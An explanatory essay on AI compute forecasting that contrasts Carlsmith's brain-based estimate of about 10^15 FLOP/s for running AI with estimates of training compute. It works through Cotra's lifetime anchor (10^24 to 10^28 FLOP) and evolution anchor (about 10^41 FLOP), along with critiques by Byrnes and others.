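# Brain FLOP per second as an estimate of the cost of running AI, not of training it

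## What the brain figure measures, and why training is a separate cost

A brain-based figure for computing power is an estimate of how fast a computer would have to calculate to do what a human brain does. The usual central value is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and forecasters of human-level artificial intelligence have used figures like it for decades. The figure covers only the computation needed to run a finished system. Nobody knows how to write such a system directly, so AI developers train their systems through a long automated process of learning from data. Training usually takes far more computation than using the result for a second or a day. Forecasters disagree about how to estimate the computation needed for training from the computation needed for running, and some doubt that it can be done at all.

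The brain figure and the computation used in training are both measured using floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. A number of FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second, is the speed at which a machine does that work, much as miles differ from miles per hour.

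These systems are mostly neural networks, programs that turn an input (a picture, a passage of text) into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. Many of the numbers in those chains are adjustable. These are the network's parameters, and training sets their values. During training, the network processes an example, and a procedure measures how far the output was from the right one, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions the network does its task well, and in most systems the parameters then stay fixed. Using the trained network is called inference. Running compute is the computation that inference takes, and training compute is the total computation used in training, in FLOP.

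### From a rate to a total

The brain figure is a rate and training compute is a total, so comparing them requires choosing a length of time. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a day comes to 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and a year to 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If two forecasters agree on the brain figure but one chooses a year and the other a thousand years, their training estimates will differ by a factor of a thousand. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the subject of the next three sections, uses the brain figure as an input, and much of the report is about this choice.

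The time is measured at the brain's own pace. A machine that performs 10^18 FLOP/s would do the same total computation as in the year above in 3.2 × 10^22 ÷ 10^18 = 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

### Where 10^15 comes from

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the computing power needed to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might perform the tasks people perform. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the figure. He finds it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and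 he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts signals between brain cells. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith estimates from the evidence that a spike arrives at each one about 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. The simplest model treats each arrival as a single addition, in which the strength of the synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. This takes 1 FLOP, so the low end of the range is 10^13 FLOP/s. He allows up to 100 FLOP per arrival for complications, which puts the high end at 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires.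 Over 10^11 neurons, this again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

The method could underestimate or overestimate the brain's FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2020 that they needed a seven-layer neural network to reproduce the behaviour of one simulated neuron from the cortex. Carlsmith estimates that this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He gives this higher figure limited weight, partly because a smaller network might do as well. He also tries the same kind of counting on a computer chip, where it gives far too high a figure. The V100, a processor common in AI work at the time, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that runs at about 10^9 ticks per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip actually performs about 10^14, so the count is too high by a factor of 200,000. The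 same factor may not apply to brains, but the example shows that counting parts can mislead when one does not understand how a machine works.

The 10^21 figure has more to do with energy. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature gives off at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Treating this as a ceiling on FLOP/s assumes that every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP can stand in for the operation. Neither assumption follows from the physics. Carlsmith finds the ceiling believable mostly on the cruder grounds that brain tissue seems to give off far more heat than the physical minimum. A single spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times that minimum.

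In an appendix he also gives probabilities across the whole range for a narrower question, which is how much computing power it would take to run a model with a working counterpart for each neuron and synapse. He gives about 15% to less than 10^13 FLOP/s, 30% to 10^13 to 10^15, 30% to 10^15 to 10^17, 20% to 10^17 to 10^21, and 5% to anything higher. That puts 45% below 10^15, slightly less than even odds. His headline claim can be slightly more confident because it covers any program that does the tasks, however unlike a brain, and allowing more programs can only lower the requirement.

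### Enough, given the right software

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, compares the question to building a bridge. Someone wants to cross a river and wonders whether they have enough bricks to build one. They count the bricks in an existing bridge and find 100,000. They now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but they have learned very little about the minimum. Similarly, the brain shows that a certain amount of computing power is enough, but a cleverer design might need much less.

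The estimate also covers only a computer's arithmetic. A real machine needs enough memory to hold the system and enough bandwidth to get data to the processor in time. Carlsmith assumes an adequate supply of both and warns readers not to conclude from his numbers that any particular computer could match a person. When Eugene Izhikevich built a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

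Carlsmith's largest assumption is that the computer has "the right software", which he says "may be very hard to create". He counts trained networks as software. In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and had a rated speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them cost about $100,000 and had a combined rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody could do with those ten chips what a person can do. If his central figure is right, the chips were fast enough but lacked a program, and training is the main way anyone now knows of getting one. The brain figure therefore assumes that we already have the program that training compute is used to produce.

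### What it takes to train an image classifier

Older forecasts, notably those of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, emphasised the date at which hardware would match the brain. Carlsmith answers that "the hardware required to run an AI system isn't enough", because one also needs the hardware to train it, along with other resources such as data. Training a system means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games against itself, and a bigger version trained on 29 million.

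His worked example is ResNet-152, a neural network of 152 layers that says what a picture shows. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image. Training it took about 10^19 FLOP, according to a 2018 analysis by Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei that he cites. The ratio is 10^19 ÷ 10^10 = 10^9, a billion. On a single V100 at its full rated speed, classifying a picture would take 10^10 ÷ 10^14 = 0.0001 seconds, and training would take 10^19 ÷ 10^14 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. It is the same network on the same chip. (The network could also run up a large bill in use: after a billion pictures, its running compute would equal its training compute.)

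The billion is a product of a few ordinary quantities. For networks of this kind, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the formula

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs.

A forward pass is one trip through the network from input to output, which is all that inference requires. An epoch is one complete run through the training examples, and training usually takes many epochs.

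The factor of 3 comes from the backward pass that learning adds to the forward pass. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters and passes the results on. The backward pass runs from the output towards the input, with two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines how to adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the numbers that came into the layer, which the layer before it needs for its own adjustment. Each calculation takes as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, as *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) sets out, so the two passes together take three times as much as the forward pass alone.

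*Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026) supports this accounting with an experiment comparing ordinary training with a rule that drops one of the two backward calculations. Ordinary training took 2.34 × 10^16 FLOP and the rule took 1.56 × 10^16, a saving of one third, as expected from removing one of three parts. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of neural networks on small devices, derives the same factor for convolutional layers, which perform most of the computation in ResNet-152. It does not establish whether the factor holds for other designs, such as transformers, the networks behind today's language models. But most of the arithmetic in transformers is also multiplication by large tables of parameters, and the argument requires little more than that, so the factor should roughly apply to them too.

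For ResNet-152, the factor of 3 accounts for only a small part of the billion. The rest is 10^9 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^8, or about 330 million showings of a picture. Training would reach that number by going through one million pictures 330 times, or ten million pictures 33 times. This estimate is rough because both figures in the ratio are powers of ten, and rounding alone could put the 330 million off by several times. The ratio can also change over time, as Carlsmith notes that the cost of training vision models has been falling.

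It helps to put the example into the same terms as the brain figure. People can recognise roughly ten images per second, by Carlsmith's estimate. If ResNet-152 worked at that pace it would run at 10 × 10^10 = 10^11 FLOP/s, and 330 million pictures would take it 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about a year. Its training compute is therefore a running rate, times about a year of looking at pictures without a break, times three:

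10^11 FLOP/s × 3.3 × 10^7 s × 3 ≈ 10^19 FLOP.

The formula for the compute needed to train a network that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s would have the same form. We would roughly know the rate and the factor of three. But the year is specific to ResNet-152 and its training images, and we can't work out what should replace it from the count of synapses and spikes.

The ratio of a billion also can't be applied directly to the brain figure, because it compares training compute with the compute for one image, whereas the brain figure is compute per second. If the same trained network processes ten images per second, the ratio of training compute to one second of running is 10^8, and at a hundred images per second it is 10^7. Multiplying 10^15 by 10^9 would assume that a second of brain activity corresponds to one image, and that a system able to do everything a person can do must be shown examples as many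 times in training as a program that labels photographs.

### The brain learns while it runs

The brain figure covers some learning as well as inference, though this report has so far treated it as the compute for inference alone. The strengths of a brain's synapses change with experience while it works, and people pick up new skills while using old ones. A typical image classifier's parameters, by contrast, stay fixed while it is in use.

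Carlsmith intends his budget to cover everything the brain can do, including learning new tasks, although many tasks need little learning once a person knows how to do them (his example is tying one's shoes). His mechanistic method adds together separate terms for ordinary signalling, learning, and other, less studied ways in which brain cells affect each other. He allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP for learning per spike through a synapse, which keeps learning within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that he had already allowed for signalling.

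Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that learning takes this little computation are suggestive rather than strong. Some of the changes are slow and rare: in adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. More than half of the energy that the cortex uses goes into ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else, so on a naive reading learning would less than double the computation. A classic rule, by which a synapse grows stronger or weaker according to the activity of the cells on either side of it, might take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Learning by gradient descent, the family of methods that AI developers use, would take about twice the computation of a network that does not learn, and three of the neuroscientists he interviewed favoured a figure close to that. One of the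 three, Konrad Kording, also suggested that the brain might be tuning its ion channels, the gates in the walls of its cells. These far outnumber synapses, so tuning them would take correspondingly more computation. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the whole estimate.

His factor for gradient descent is two, while the accounting for artificial networks gives three, because he assumes the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass rather than twice as much. This difference hardly matters in an estimate whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

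The brain figure includes an allowance for learning. If learning takes about as much compute as signalling, a system with the brain's abilities that had stopped learning, as a typical AI system has once training ends, could run on roughly half as many FLOP per second. If the brain figure is multiplied by a period of learning to estimate total training compute, also multiplying by three for the backward pass would count learning twice.

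The allowance covers the compute the brain uses for learning each second, though researchers don't agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith remarks that the training behind the best AI systems seems inefficient in various ways compared with the brain's learning. An artificial network could match the brain's FLOP per second, learning included, and still need many more seconds of experience to acquire the same skill.

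## The view that training costs about one human lifetime of brain activity

Growing up is the only process known to produce the full range of human abilities. Newborns can't talk, read or count, but by the age of thirty some people can run a laboratory. This suggests estimating the compute needed to train an AI by multiplying the brain's FLOP per second by the number of seconds a person takes to grow up. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calls this the lifetime anchor. It is one of six hypotheses in her report about the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

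For the image classifier ResNet-152, the corresponding time was about a year of looking at pictures. The lifetime anchor replaces that year with a childhood and drops the factor of three, because the brain figure already covers learning. If a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s can do everything a brain does, including learning, then running it for the length of a childhood is enough to produce an adult's abilities, provided its software learns as well as a child's brain does and starts with whatever a child inherits.

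### The arithmetic

Cotra assumes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. The raw anchor is therefore

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

That is only ten times the roughly 10^23 FLOP that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra treats AlphaStar as the most compute-intensive training run of 2019.

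Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain figure runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and one could also stop the clock at 18 years, which is 18 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. Multiplying each rate by each length of time gives these totals:

| Brain figure | 18 years (5.7 × 10^8 s) | 32 years (10^9 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
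| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

The choice of age matters much less than the choice of rate. Stopping at 18 cuts the total by a little under half, while going from the lowest rate to the highest multiplies it by 10,000. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks even 18 years may be too long. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he points out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that they didn't spend every minute of those 15 years learning efficiently. But 15 years still comes to 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of Cotra's total.

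Developers could train a system on 32 years of experience in much less time. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so Byrnes estimates that using ten times the compute at the same speed would take 140 days, with the system going through about 80 seconds of experience every second. This assumes that the work can be divided among many chips as well as AlphaStar's was. Some learning has to happen in order, since people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and Byrnes doesn't know how far several copies of a brain-like system could study different things at once and then pool what they learned. That would affect how long training takes, but not necessarily the total compute. The total would grow if developers needed several attempts, and Byrnes expects one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller experiments.

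### Why compare training to childhood?

Evolution shaped the human genome over hundreds of millions of years, and each brain then learns for a few decades to produce an adult mind. In AI development, people write a learning algorithm, which then produces a trained model. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and the way an adult thinks to the trained model. He argues that the genome, at under a gigabyte, is too small to hold much of what an adult knows. In this analogy, evolution corresponds to the engineers' work of writing the code, not to any part of the training run.

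The one-lifetime estimate only works if engineers can design a good enough learning algorithm themselves, and much of Byrnes's essay argues that they can. People who wanted machines that fly studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested designs, rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms directly, although they often let a computer tune a few settings.

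His explanation is that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for anyone to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second, but it has to capture a great many details about what trucks and dogs look like. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer but work by fairly simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to turn up again.

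Searching for a learning algorithm automatically is also difficult in practice. If each candidate has to train for months before anyone can tell how good it is, the search can test very few of them. Byrnes estimates that it would yield only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust a human design but not to invent one from scratch.

Some commenters on the essay disagreed about what training produces. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed, so its training, like evolution, produced something that learns. One commenter therefore compared natural selection to the training algorithm and the whole human brain to what the algorithm produces. Another thought that slow progress on this learned ability to learn had raised the likely training requirement from about 10^28 operations to about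 10^33, both far above the 10^24 in a lifetime of brain activity.

Byrnes replies that GPT-3 can't keep building on what it picks up this way, if only because it can take in a limited amount of text at once. He expects human-level AI to keep changing its parameters while it works, as a brain changes its synapses. Such a system would have no sharp line between training and running. The disagreement is about whether training only has to add knowledge to an algorithm that already learns as well as a child, or also has to produce that algorithm. A lifetime of brain activity is a natural estimate of training compute only if engineers have supplied the algorithm.

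Byrnes makes the same comparison in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), using the ratio of training compute to running compute. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain compute as having that engineer work for a year. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, had put the corresponding ratio for AI at several hundred million. If that ratio is 3 × 10^8, it is larger than the human one by a factor of 3 × 10^8 ÷ 20 = 1.5 × 10^7, or about seven orders of magnitude.

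Byrnes has no great explanation for the gap and attributes it mostly to different algorithms. He also reports Carl Shulman's argument that a brain of our size would ideally learn for millions of years, but our ancestors would have died of other causes long before then. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the gap, partly because people's skills seem to level off well within a lifetime. Even if Shulman is right, a lifetime of learning would still be enough to reach human ability, since people reach it in that time. A machine with the brain's capacity would have more to gain from further training.

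### From 10^24 to 10^27

Cotra uses 10^24 FLOP as a starting point, not as her estimate of the compute needed for training. She then asks how much worse the learning methods of 2020 would be than a child's brain. She had already assumed that running AI would take about ten times the brain figure, or 10^16 FLOP/s. She thinks the gap for training should be larger than a factor of ten, for several reasons.

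AI systems of the time had already trained on the equivalent of 100 to 10,000 human lifetimes of experience without becoming transformative. Infants are also born with some useful expectations about the world, and developers might have to use extra compute to give a machine the same expectations.

Her third reason is that inefficiency compounds. A network that performs ten times as many FLOP for each second of experience usually has about ten times as many parameters, and a network with more parameters needs more experience to train. If it needs about ten times as much experience, total training compute rises by a factor of about 100.

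Cotra's remaining reason is an analogy with the energy a living thing uses. She thinks brain FLOP/s resembles the rate at which it consumes energy while alive, because both are continuing rates, and that the FLOP of a whole childhood resemble the energy needed to grow it, because both are totals spent on producing something that works. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. He found that the human technologies were about 1 to 3 orders of magnitude worse on energy consumption and about 3 to 5 orders of magnitude worse on cost of manufacture.

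If the same gaps applied to computation, AI would need

10^15 × (10^1 to 10^3) = 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s to run, and

10^24 × (10^3 to 10^5) = 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP to train.

Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" chooses a factor of 1,000 for training, so her median is 10^24 × 10^3 = 10^27 FLOP. Both this factor and her factor of ten for running compute are at the low end of Christiano's ranges.

The analogy suggests a larger gap for training than for running, but it only weakly supports any particular number, because Christiano compared physical objects. The difficulty of building a wing or an eye in a factory may have little to do with the difficulty of writing a learning algorithm.

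Byrnes objects that the adjustment counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith has already converted neurons and synapses into FLOP, which are units of what computers do. Byrnes illustrates the problem with electricity. Suppose a computer performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. Matching the brain would then take 10^15 ÷ (5 × 10^9) = 200,000 watts, against the brain's 20, so the computer is already 10,000 times less efficient. It would make no sense to add another factor of 1,000 on the grounds that human artefacts are generally worse than natural ones, and arrive at 200 million watts. (A commenter pointed out that AI chips do about a thousand times more low-precision arithmetic per joule than Byrnes had assumed. This lowers the wattage but leaves his argument alone.)

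The example is a reason not to add a penalty for inefficient hardware. But Cotra's factor of 1,000 also covers inefficient learning. A program might need a hundred childhoods to learn what a person learns in one, and Carlsmith's conversion doesn't rule that out. Byrnes's answer assumes that engineers will have found the brain's own learning algorithm. A program using that algorithm would need about as much experience as a person, so its training compute could exceed the raw anchor only by the same factor by which its running compute exceeded the brain figure.

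Byrnes expects the factor to end up well below one, once engineers have had a few years to improve the code. His example is a small circuit of perhaps 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around in a loop. A programmer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or write a single line of code that calculates a sine wave. Carlsmith's method starts from the neurons, so if much of the brain could be simplified like this, a childhood of equivalent learning would take less than 10^24 FLOP. No one knows whether much of the brain can be, and a circuit that generates a rhythm is an unusually easy case.

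### From 10^27 to 10^28

Cotra's probability distribution around her median was very wide, because the multiplier that accounts for inefficient methods had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. Much of it therefore fell on amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020. She thought this implausible, because if training a transformative model were that cheap, someone would probably have done it already.

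So she ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and left the probabilities above 10^27 unchanged. Between the two, she kept a share of the original probability that rises with the exponent. If that share rises linearly, she kept a quarter of the probability around 10^24, half around 10^25 and three quarters around 10^26.

This removed about 30% of the distribution, all from below the old median of 10^27 FLOP. Half of the remaining 70% is 35%, so the new median is about 10^28 FLOP, the value with 35% of the original distribution above it.

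There are three different numbers for the lifetime anchor, and summaries sometimes confuse them. A childhood of brain activity comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's allowance for worse methods raises the median to 10^27, and ruling out what was already affordable raises it to 10^28, the compute of 10,000 childhoods. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, describes 10^27 as the result of plugging in the numbers for brain FLOP/s, but that figure already includes the factor of 1,000 for worse methods.

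### Why Cotra gives it only 5%

Even after these adjustments, Cotra gives the lifetime hypothesis a probability of only about 5%, the lowest of the six. The hypothesis adds less than that to her probability that 10^24 FLOP would be enough, because she has removed most of its weight at that level.

One of her reasons is that the hypothesis fits badly with how neural networks learn. Suppose a transformative model has 10^15 parameters and performs 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. Training it with 10^27 FLOP would give it 10^27 ÷ 10^16 = 10^11 seconds of experience, which is 100 lifetimes but only one second for every 10,000 parameters. The trends she extrapolated from existing networks imply that it would need far more experience.

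She sees two ways around this and thinks both unlikely. The model could be much smaller, at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, and learn from tasks that give feedback every few seconds. But it would then use at most a thousandth of the brain's estimated FLOP/s, so human designers would have to do far better than natural selection did. Alternatively, a large model could learn from far less data than existing trends suggest, but she knew of no plausible way to achieve that within a few years. Byrnes replies that those trends describe deep neural networks, and he sees no reason why a fundamentally different learning algorithm would follow them.

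The market argument also counts against the hypothesis. Cotra describes it as almost a factor of two against, but she also reports that the hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability, which would be a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4. This discrepancy is small compared with the rest of her reasons, and the 5% is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

### Would some company have done it already?

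AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train. At the same price per FLOP, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost $10 million, 10^26 FLOP $1 billion, and 10^27 FLOP $10 billion. Cotra points out that many companies could have afforded to spend between $30 million and $1 billion on a system that would transform the economy, but none had built one. If the lifetime hypothesis were right, investors would also have been greatly undervaluing AI companies, and the yearly economic value of AI could have jumped very quickly from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions. She doesn't think markets are always efficient or progress is always gradual, but she considers this major evidence against the hypothesis.

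The argument is strong against the raw anchor but much weaker against 10^27 FLOP, because a training run of that size would have cost $10 billion, an extraordinary gamble in 2020. Cotra's adjustment reflects this by leaving everything above 10^27 FLOP unchanged.

Even for the cheaper amounts of compute, the companies' inaction is weaker evidence than it may seem. According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which relies mainly on Cotra's figures, the largest publicly documented runs as of 2020 each cost only a few million dollars in compute. So no company had publicly tried a $30 million run and failed. They had held back, perhaps because they expected it to fail or had been given no good reason to expect success. Cotra has a better version of the argument, that companies should at least have trained models with a massive economic impact by then. If 10^25 FLOP were enough to transform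 the economy, 10^23 FLOP should have produced something very profitable, and it hadn't. This assumes that ability grows fairly smoothly with compute.

Both versions also assume that the companies had a suitable learning algorithm. "People can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist," Byrnes writes. A company in 2020 could have bought 10^24 FLOP of computing, but this would not have produced transformative AI if nobody knew how to make a machine learn like a child. The absence of transformative AI would then be due to missing software, and we couldn't infer from it how much compute the right software needs.

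This contradicts Cotra less than it seems to, because her estimates are explicitly about the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Her inference was reasonable for those, and more direct evidence soon supported it. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, and it was not transformative. Cotra expects better algorithms to lower the requirement in later years, possibly even below 10^23 FLOP. Karnofsky likewise says in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his plain-language summary of her report, that her forecasts could prove too conservative if researchers found a far more efficient way to train AI.

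In his reply to Cotra, Byrnes assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm although nobody does yet, and that researchers will eventually work it out before another approach produces transformative AI. If so, he thinks there is a better than 25% chance that training would cost under $10 million, and a similar chance that developers would be less than ten years from using the algorithm at full scale. They would not need to wait for cheaper hardware, because enough hardware already exists.

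Byrnes doesn't fully believe these assumptions, and he gives no evidence for them in the essay. When a commenter asked why anyone should expect the algorithm to be simple enough for people to understand, he replied that he was only arguing about what would follow if it were. He accepts that it might instead be too complicated for anyone to design by hand. Developers would then need a computer to search through many possible learning algorithms, and they would have to pay for that search as well as for the lifetime of training.

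## The view that training must repeat the search done by evolution

A child can learn to talk, read and reason within one lifetime because it is born with a brain that learns very well. Natural selection produced that brain by acting on an enormous number of nervous systems over more than half a billion years. If engineers have to search for an equally good learner, evolution is the only successful search they can use as a guide. Including evolution's computation raises the estimate from the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP to about 10^41 FLOP.

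Evolution works like very slow training. Animals differ slightly in their genes, and those that leave more offspring pass on more of them. Programmers imitate this with genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program, score each one on a task, and copy the best with small random changes. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that the scoring typically takes most of the computation. Testing whether a change to a brain is an improvement requires letting the brain develop, learn and act. Rerunning evolution would therefore take roughly as many FLOP as running all the brains that natural selection tested.

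Cotra calls this the evolution anchor. It assumes that human-designed methods save very little compute compared with simulating natural selection from a primitive start, such as a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells. She gives only about a 10% chance that training needs roughly this much compute, but about a 90% chance that this much or less would be enough, even with 2020 methods. Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had earlier made a similar but looser argument that if a blind process could produce intelligence, human engineers probably can too.

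### Adding up every nervous system

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that animals performed at any one moment. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first neurons to the split between animals and other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 6 × 10^8 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

For the computation at any one moment, she uses nematodes, a group of small worms with somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 members alive today. The best-known species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. She then treats the average ancestor over the whole period as an animal of this size, with 10^21 of them alive at a time:

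10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

This is 10^18 times the 10^23 FLOP that trained AlphaStar. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, the run would have cost 10^24 dollars.

People contribute very little to the total. Today's population performs about 7 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms, but the population has been this large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before agriculture at under 10^7. Even if 10^7 people had been alive throughout the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, they would have performed 10^7 × 10^15 × 1.9 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^36 FLOP, about 1/50,000 of Cotra's total. Raising the brain estimate to 10^17 FLOP/s would increase their share to about 0.2%.

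This estimate depends on the number of FLOP assigned to each synapse and hardly at all on the human brain figure. Cotra assumes that worms perform a little over 1 FLOP/s per synapse, at the low end of the 1 to 10 that a brain figure of 10^15 implies for people. If simulating a synapse took a hundred times as many FLOP, the total would be 10^43 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years earlier, using insects. They multiplied 10^19 insects by the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, then added a factor of ten for other animals, to get 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. Over a billion years, this comes to

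10^25 × 10^3 × 3.2 × 10^16 ≈ 3 × 10^44 FLOP,

about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. They also considered cruder and more detailed models of neurons. Their full range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s for a computer that finishes in a year, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. (The low end seems to be a slip. Their crudest model takes about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s rather than 10^31.) Cotra's figure falls inside the range, but so would almost any other.

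### Why 10^41 might be more than enough

Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, so an engineer with that goal could avoid much of the waste. Cotra gives two examples. Animal population sizes depend on what the surroundings can support, and she thinks they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die in a drought while a duller one survives because it happens to live near water. An artificial environment could test the desired behaviour much more directly.

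Shulman and Bostrom add that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They say that avoiding these inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's figure, these savings would leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The last is a thousandth of what it took to train the image classifier ResNet-152. The inefficiencies are therefore a good reason to expect a saving, but we can infer almost nothing from them about its size.

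AlphaStar is some direct evidence that engineers can do better than natural selection. For this comparison, Cotra assumes that our ancestors performed about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second rather than 10^25. AlphaStar's training run, at about 10^23 FLOP, then equals about 0.03 seconds of evolution, or 0.01 seconds at the higher rate. If human methods were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like, but it can play StarCraft II. She makes the same point about recognising objects and controlling movement, both of which animals were under strong pressure to do well.

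In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt compare evolution's compute with the compute used to train the language model GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about two seconds of evolution at Cotra's main rate. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to take the anchor seriously when so much progress has come from so little compute.

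These comparisons are strong evidence against the prediction that training will require 10^41 FLOP. They are weaker evidence that 10^41 FLOP would be enough, because AlphaStar learned only one game and the saving might be much smaller for a general learner. In the discussion under Ege Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, one commenter argued that a theory that conflicted so badly with the success of deep learning deserved no further consideration. Erdil replied that the figure was only an upper bound. Training runs had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and he didn't think the resulting progress could rule out a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP for human-level AI.

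Cotra's other reason for confidence is the size of the run. With 10^41 FLOP, developers could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020 and still give it much more data than existing trends suggest it needs. She doubts even experts could be confident such a run would fail, since most have never considered one. She would find a 25% chance of failure defensible, but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

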